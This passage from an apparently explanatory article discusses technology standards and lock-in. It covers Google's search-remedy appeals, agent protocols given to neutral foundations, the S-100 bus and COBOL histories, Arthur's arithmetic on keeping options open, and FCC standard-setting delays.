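Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. The government filed its own appeal in February. There is no convincing estimate yet of how the remedies have affected Google's share of searches, and one will be hard to make because chatbots were changing the market at the same time.

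### Agent standards without an owner

If nobody owns a standard, it can stay in use for decades without anybody being able to exploit it. Other manufacturers copied the electrical connections of the Altair, an early home computer. According to Berg, the industry gave the connections a generic name, the S-100 bus, so that no company would have a special advantage, and a committee later decided what each pin should do.

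AI companies have begun to do the same with the standards that connect software agents. In June 2025, Google gave its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies exchange messages, to the non-profit Linux Foundation. In December, Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol to a new fund that it had set up under the same foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

Leaving a standard is no easier under neutral ownership, because a tool maker who abandons the protocol still loses access to every assistant that uses it. But Anthropic can no longer change the terms on its own to hurt a competitor, so if the protocol becomes a poor choice, the main difficulty will be getting its users to switch together. Large companies may still have more influence than small ones over a foundation's technical decisions. Nobody has measured whether open governance has made customers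 more likely to change assistants.

A neutral committee cannot force a powerful company to cooperate. Berg recalls that IBM at first refused to support COBOL, a programming language meant to run on every manufacturer's computers. The US government, as a major buyer, pressed for it, and the language became a national standard in 1968, though different versions remained. Governments that buy AI agents could use their contracts to apply similar pressure. Competition authorities would have to watch the committee's meetings, since companies that meet to discuss connectors can also discuss prices, as the southern railways did.

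### What it costs to keep options open

Keeping several technologies in use protects a market against choosing the wrong one, but each then has fewer users. In Arthur's second example, a hundred people gain 1,495 in total if they all choose A and 1,885 if they all choose B. If a government keeps them evenly split, the total is only 1,190, which is less than if they all used A, the inferior technology.

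A short trial risks much less. Suppose the first ten people try B and learn whether it will improve as the table shows. If it will, everyone else chooses B, and the total is 1,885. If not, the other 90 choose A, and the total is 1,354, which is 141 less than if everyone had chosen A from the start. Success would bring a gain of 390, so the trial is worthwhile if B has at least a 27% chance of succeeding. But a government that ran such trials for ten doubtful technologies could easily lose more than it gained, and Arthur warns that exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs.

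Delay in choosing a standard can also do harm. In the early 1980s American companies hoped to sell videotex, a service for shopping and banking through a television screen. The FCC left the choice of technical standard to the market. Berg blames the service's slow growth partly on delays in agreeing on a standard, but also on the many substitutes that Americans already had. A quick decision might not have helped. In 1950 the FCC chose a standard for colour television, and three years later it had to reverse the decision.

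Designers can sometimes leave room for change within a standard. The committee that took over the S-100 bus reserved some of its pins for future uses and left others for manufacturers to use as they liked. New equipment could then do things nobody had planned for, without people having to throw away their existing computers.
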